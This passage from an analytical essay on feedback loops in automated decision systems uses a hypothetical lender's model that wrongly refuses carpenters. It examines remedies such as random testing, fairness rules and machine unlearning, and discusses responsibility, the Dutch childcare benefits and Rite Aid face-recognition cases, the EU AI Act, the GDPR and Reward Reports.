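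These records also help the lender repair damage outside the model. The lender can use a list of refused carpenters, with the model version that refused each one, to invite them to apply again. If every stored score is tagged with its model version, the lender can also find and recompute the scores from the faulty version. Keeping files on refused people for years reduces their privacy, as Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge.

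### Fairness rules that help at first

A lender that suspects its model of unfairness might require equal approval rates for different groups. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what such rules do to the people they are meant to help. In their illustration with US credit scores, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

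75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive when p is above two thirds. Our lender needs p to be at least 91%, so a rule that makes it approve people with a p of 80% costs it money but raises their scores by 30 points on average. If it can equalise approval rates only by lending to people with a p of 60%, their scores fall by 15 points on average.

Liu and colleagues analysed one round of lending. She and colleagues describe how the harm can build up over several. The lender meets its target at launch, but if the newly approved group defaults more often, that group's scores fall, and the lender has to approve applicants with even lower scores to meet the target again. A target based on creditworthy applicants avoids some of this, but the simulation by Palit and colleagues showed that it can miss people who have stopped applying. Baumann also identifies fairness rules that leave some subgroups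 significantly worse off.

An equal-approval rule would work well for carpenters, because it would make the lender approve people who repay 94% of the time, and their repayments would correct the model. The same rule does damage when the model's low prediction is accurate. The lender can't tell these cases apart until it has outcomes, so it should run a small random test before adopting a permanent rule.

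### What machine unlearning removes

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records. The surest method is to retrain the model without them, which for a lending model may take minutes. For larger models, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation needed by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them.

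Suppose the lender discovers that three of the six defaults by carpenters were clerical errors. Removing those records leaves 3 defaults in 47 loans, or 94% repayment, and the model starts approving carpenters again. Unlearning is the right tool for this kind of error. But if all six defaults really happened, there is no false record to remove. The problem is then that outcomes are missing for 15,000 carpenters, and deleting records can't supply those outcomes.

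Retraining a large language model from scratch is too expensive for most deletions, so developers adjust the existing weights instead, but the information often survives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's general abilities left an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove. That rose to 83% when the weights were stored at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, undid leading unlearning methods with 16 steps of further training.

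*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that training a new model to imitate one that has undergone unlearning passes on the wanted behaviour but leaves behind much of the knowledge that unlearning had only hidden. This takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but far more than brief fine-tuning.

Even perfect unlearning corrects only one model. If the lender erased every taxi driver from its training data, the drivers who defaulted at 25% interest would still have bad credit records, and other lenders' models would still learn from them. The marketing database would keep its old scores, and any later model trained on the first model's outputs would keep what it learned from them. The formal goal of unlearning is a model trained on the same data minus the deleted records, but without those records the lender would have made different decisions and collected different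 data.

### When the organisation has adapted

A correction can be technically easy but hard to put into practice. Karlan and Zinman's lender instructed its loan officers to follow the computer's decision in every case. When the computer reversed one of their rejections, they complied only 53% of the time, partly because their pay gave them reasons to avoid risk. If our lender corrects the carpenters' score after its staff have spent three years learning that carpenters are bad customers, the staff will still refuse many of them.

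Other parts of the company have adapted to the old scores too. Programs and rules are tuned to them, the website no longer lists "carpenter" among its example customers, and the officers who used to interview applicants have left. Each of these is easy to change alone, but the lender has to change them all together while it keeps serving customers. A company may also change before it can act on what it has learned. A bank holding company absorbed the South African lender before it could apply the results.

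Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, argues that oversight after the fact comes too late for harms of this kind, because they build up through many individually acceptable actions. Basir recommends that designers instead make unacceptable states unreachable. The paper goes too far in claiming that a system which runs long enough will eventually enter any reachable bad state, since some are so unlikely that no real system would ever get there. But the practical advice is sound. Our lender could have required every trade's approval rate to stay above zero, and had a few officers decide a share of cases without the model to maintain their skills.

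The table ranks the remedies by how much lock-in they can undo, with the most useful first.

| Remedy | Path dependence | Self-confirming error | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Helps if new outcomes can outweigh old ones | Can undo it, given enough cases | No effect |
| Old data and provenance records | Allow a restart from data the model didn't shape | Help if old data cover the refused cases | Make dependent systems easier to find |
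| Reweighting and causal adjustment | Can undo it if every option had a known chance | Fail where that chance was zero | No effect |
| Rollback | Works early, before people and records change | Works only if the old system decided differently | Works while staff can still run the old system |
| Fairness constraints | Can offset an early disadvantage or deepen it | Help if they produce the missing outcomes | No effect |
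| Machine unlearning | Removes early records known to be false | Can't supply missing outcomes | No effect |

None of these fully removes the obstacles to switching models. To do that, the lender has to backfill stored scores, rewrite the rules that depend on them and retrain its staff. It should make the test loans first, because otherwise it may spend a year moving the whole company to a model that still scores carpenters incorrectly.

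## Responsibility and law when a system produces its own evidence

Suppose one of the refused carpenters complains to a regulator before the lender has made any test loans. The lender can show that its model fits its records, that the customers it approved repay about as often as predicted, and that 6 of the 50 carpenters it once lent to defaulted. But the records contain no later loans to carpenters because the lender refused to make them, so its defence rests partly on evidence that the disputed decisions produced.

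Accountability requires evidence that the system's decisions didn't influence. A regulator reviewing a lender, for example, has to compare the lender's decisions with something like repayment by randomly approved applicants. That evidence may not exist yet, and a person who complains about a decision usually can't collect it.

The harm is also spread over many people and several years. The lender refused 15,000 carpenters in three years, and about 14,100 of them would have repaid. If it retrained the model every year, three versions made those refusals, perhaps under three teams, each of which correctly fitted the model to its records. The marketing program and other lenders then added to the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 about the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that nobody seems responsible for what it does.

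### Who should answer

Developers choose the training data, the outcome to predict and often the retraining schedule, so they are in a good position to foresee a loop. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) want the designers of safety-critical systems to become more like civil engineers, whose qualifications public authorities certify. The main objection to holding developers responsible is that they don't control how customers use a model. Two lenders could buy the same model, but only the lender that never approves anyone below its cutoff would lock in the model's error about carpenters.

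Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can no longer predict what they will do. This excuses feedback loops less than it seems to. Although nobody could have predicted that a lending model would harm carpenters in particular, it was obvious that refused applicants would leave no repayment records.

The organisation that deploys a model sets the cutoff, benefits from the decisions and can collect the missing outcomes, but it may not understand the model it has bought. A small clinic can't inspect a sepsis model's training data and may not know that the vendor has retrained it. A lender can't see that its competitors, using the same credit score, have refused the same people.

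Others would hold responsible the official who relied on the output, because that official was the last person who could have stopped a wrong decision. Public officials in particular owe people reasons for their decisions. But an official sees one case at a time, and a feedback loop shows up only across many cases. Officials may also have absorbed the model's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

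Credit agencies, police officers and hospitals supply data, and they are often the only ones who can fix a mistake at its source. But accurate data can still mislead. The taxi drivers who paid 25% interest did default, and a credit agency that reported the defaults did nothing wrong. The system also harms many of the people who supply data, and they had no choice about supplying it.

The main duty probably belongs with the deployer, because evidence from outside the system depends on decisions that only the deployer can make. The developer should have to help the deployer gather it by warning of likely loops, keeping old versions of the model and letting customers randomise some decisions. A regulator could then ask whether a lender, for example, ever checked what happened to the people it refused, without having to prove which version of the model harmed whom.

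European product liability law puts more of the burden on developers. A 2024 directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers only death, injury, property damage and lost data, so it might help a patient but not a carpenter who was turned down.

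### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch benefits office used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and found this unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 the authority fined the tax administration, which includes the benefits office, €2.75 million.

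In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International described the model as self-learning and trained on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. It also reported that staff who checked flagged applications got no explanation of the scores. If those staff were blamed for the model's errors, they would be a clear case of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The tax administration also stored suspicions of fraud in a separate database, known by its Dutch initials, FSV. It held the names of about 270,000 people when the administration switched it off in February 2020. Some people could not get a payment plan or help with their debts because they were on the list. The data protection authority found that entries were inaccurate or out of date and that the administration had kept them too long. In 2022 the authority imposed another fine, this one of €3.7 million.

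These findings establish that there was discrimination and that stored labels affected later decisions, but not how strong any feedback loop was. If the model's training examples came mostly from applications that earlier scores had singled out, errors would have been found mainly where those scores directed the checks, as with the officer in the urn model. A random sample of applications would not have created this loop. The authority didn't need to settle the question, because using nationality in this way was unlawful with or without a loop.

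The fraud labels could plausibly have created a feedback loop too. Someone who is refused a payment plan is more likely to fall behind on payments, and might then look more like a fraudster. But the authority's findings don't measure this effect, or show that the labels became training data for the risk model.

The model also accounts for only part of the scandal. Much of the damage came from investigations that people had started, and from a rule that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed, and the government resigned the next month. Responsibility was hard to assign even though the same state ran the model, kept the labels and demanded the money, with no outside vendor to blame.

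### Rite Aid's watchlist

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. In some stores, the software compared customers with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. According to the FTC (2023), the company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. For most people on the list, employees were instructed to approach them and ask them to leave.

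The FTC alleges that thousands of these alerts were wrong. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added a picture that set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of those alerts, all of them bad matches, but Rite Aid left the picture on the watchlist. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts, so the company couldn't work out how often the system was wrong.

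Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement reported in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, the company said the allegations concerned a pilot that it had run in a limited number of stores and ended more than three years earlier.

The complaint describes missing outcome data and errors that stayed in storage, but not a closed feedback loop. A loop was possible because Rite Aid took some of its watchlist pictures from the face recognition cameras, so a customer whom staff confronted after a false match could have ended up on the list. The complaint doesn't allege that this happened, or that the software vendors retrained their models on the alerts.

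The choice of stores could also have skewed the watchlist. About 60% of the stores with the technology were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with roughly 20% of all Rite Aid stores. If having the technology led staff there to add more people, the list would partly reflect where Rite Aid had looked for shoplifters. Police patrols create the same problem, though the complaint again does not measure the effect.

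The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. The company had 45 days to delete all customer photos and videos connected with the system, along with any "data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". It also had to find the third parties that had received this material and instruct them to delete it. The order exempted government bodies, so police departments could keep whatever Rite Aid had given them.

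The order holds any other biometric surveillance system to the kind of outside standard that the carpenters' regulator lacks. Rite Aid would have to test how far the system's results can be verified with evidence that doesn't come from such a system, such as government-issued identification. It would also have to record whether each result was wrong and how staff responded, and remove pictures linked to two or more wrong results every month. Under that rule, staff would have removed the Bronx picture quickly if they had recorded what happened.

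The FTC put nearly all of the responsibility on Rite Aid, which deployed the software. One vendor's contract had disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, and the order affects vendors mainly by requiring Rite Aid to bind them by contract and tell them what to delete. The complaint treats mistakes by store employees largely as the company's failure to train them. Employees learned how to use the software but not how to compare faces, and they generally couldn't see how confident the software was in a match. Holding Rite Aid responsible seems fair, since it never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the product. But this does little to prevent that vendor from selling the same product to another chain.

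### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name. Paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. High-risk uses include credit scoring and hiring, but not ordinary music or video recommendations. Developers must remove or minimise the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's "input for future operations", and address any such loops with suitable measures.

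"Input for future operations" could cover both the training data for the next model and a credit score that a refusal has lowered. "Biased outputs" is narrower. A correct sepsis warning that leads doctors to prevent the predicted outcome isn't biased, but it still leaves a misleading record for the next model.

It is less clear whether the paragraph covers a lender that retrains its model every three months. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read it as applying specifically to online learning, in which a model updates continuously as data arrive. They contrast this with offline models, which developers train once on a fixed dataset. Periodic retraining falls between the two.

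The Act's wording doesn't mention online learning, so systems that "continue to learn" could include such a lender's, although one could argue that it doesn't qualify because engineers replace one fixed model with another. A feedback loop can do as much damage with quarterly retraining as with nightly retraining. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a practical guide to the Act, illustrates feedback with a hiring system retrained on its own output, and doesn't say that the retraining has to be continuous.

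Article 43(4) of the Act also supports the broader reading. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that "continue to learn" if the provider planned those changes at the first assessment. A lender that relied on this exemption for its quarterly updates could hardly tell a regulator applying Article 15(4) that its system does not continue to learn. Periodic retraining is therefore probably covered, but this is unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

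Even if Article 15(4) doesn't apply, Article 15(1) requires every high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers of offline systems may have to address feedback loops under this rule, because loops can affect accuracy. They also note that the Act doesn't define consistent performance, and that machine learning researchers often measure it by how little a metric varies over time. A model that has locked in an error could do very well on that measure. For example, the lender's model stays equally accurate on approved customers while it keeps refusing carpenters.

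Much will depend on technical standards, since the Act presumes that a company complies if it follows an approved standard. A non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, points to a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness. If the final version lets developers measure accuracy only on the cases they approved, they will be able to comply with Article 15 without detecting wrongful rejections, the errors that feedback hides best.

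None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives a private lender a reason to keep its old design, adding a legal obstacle to switching to the technical ones. It is again unclear whether retraining, which changes a model's weights, counts as a change in design.

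Developers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says this should help catch risks from systems that continue to learn, and that monitoring should include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. That could matter for lenders that share a credit score. But monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement, which may include the patrol records a developer would need to find a feedback loop in policing. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

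### Correcting a score about yourself

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. It also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually ask for human review and contest the result.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the right to correction applies to scores as well as to the data behind them. In one of the guidelines' examples, a medical computer system places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. But that classification isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never develops the disease, because it only expressed a probability.

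A carpenter faces the same difficulty. If the lender has recorded the wrong income, the carpenter can have it corrected and the score recalculated. But to show that the 88% figure itself is wrong, the carpenter would need repayment records from many other carpenters, and the lender has none from the past three years. Even a successful complaint would change one person's score without changing the model.

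The EU's highest court has made it harder for companies to shift responsibility to one another. In December 2023, it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by arguing that the lender had the final say. In February 2025, the court held that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of how an automated system used their data. A person could learn from such an explanation that being a carpenter lowered their score, but not whether lowering it was justified.

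These rights would have been little help to people who didn't know they were on the Dutch fraud list. The risk model is also a hard case, because it selected people for investigation but staff made the decisions. A court might not consider those decisions to be based solely on automated processing, however much the score influenced what staff expected to find.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

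The FTC had required other companies to delete algorithms before Rite Aid. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models built with users' pictures, and in 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children. The usual reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep the benefits of data it had no right to use.

Deleting a whole model avoids the technical problem of unlearning, in which supposedly erased information survives in the weights. But when deletion is used as a remedy for feedback, it can destroy the evidence needed to investigate the loop. Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy pictures and derived data that might have helped an investigator find the people it had wrongly accused or check whether false matches had led to new watchlist entries. A regulator that suspects a loop should secure a copy of the records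 before ordering their deletion. Under the European Union's new rules, the AI Office can order companies it supervises to retain data and documents it needs for an assessment.

Deletion also wouldn't correct the error about carpenters, because a new model would learn from the same 50 loans.

The legal basis for this remedy in the United States is fairly weak. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide in those cases how far the FTC's power extends. People harmed by a model can't use these orders to demand its deletion, and the FTC's priorities can change. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. That order concerned fake reviews, not deletion, but its cancellation shows that the FTC can reopen even a final order. The ban on Rite Aid has lost most of its practical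 effect because the chain closed its last stores in October 2025.

### Reports that change with the system

Developers often document a model in a "model card", which describes its purpose, performance and limits at one point in time. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a new card for every version would not be enough. Model cards don't explain why the designers chose a particular learning method, what they expected of it or what evidence would change their minds. Successive updates can also interfere with efforts to limit harm, and a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

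Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, documents that developers would start before deployment and keep revising afterwards. Each report would record what the system optimises, which kinds of feedback the designers considered, why they made those choices and when they will revise the report. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, but the proposal also covers ordinary models that a company retrains.

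Our lender could have predicted in its report, before launch, that refused applicants would leave no repayment records. It could also have required a review whenever the approval rate for any trade fell to zero. The rate for carpenters would have triggered that review almost immediately. Three years later, a regulator could have seen that the lender had expected the problem and checked whether it had acted.

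Gilbert and colleagues want third parties to be able to audit these reports and people to be able to challenge design choices in court. That would help with the problem of many hands, because the report would connect each version to the decisions behind it. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with several systems, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, but examples can't show whether such reports prevent harm. A company that writes its own report can choose conditions it never expects to meet, or judge itself by records its model has shaped. For the report to be useful as evidence, the company should commit in advance to a measurement that its model can't influence, such as the repayment rate on loans granted at random.
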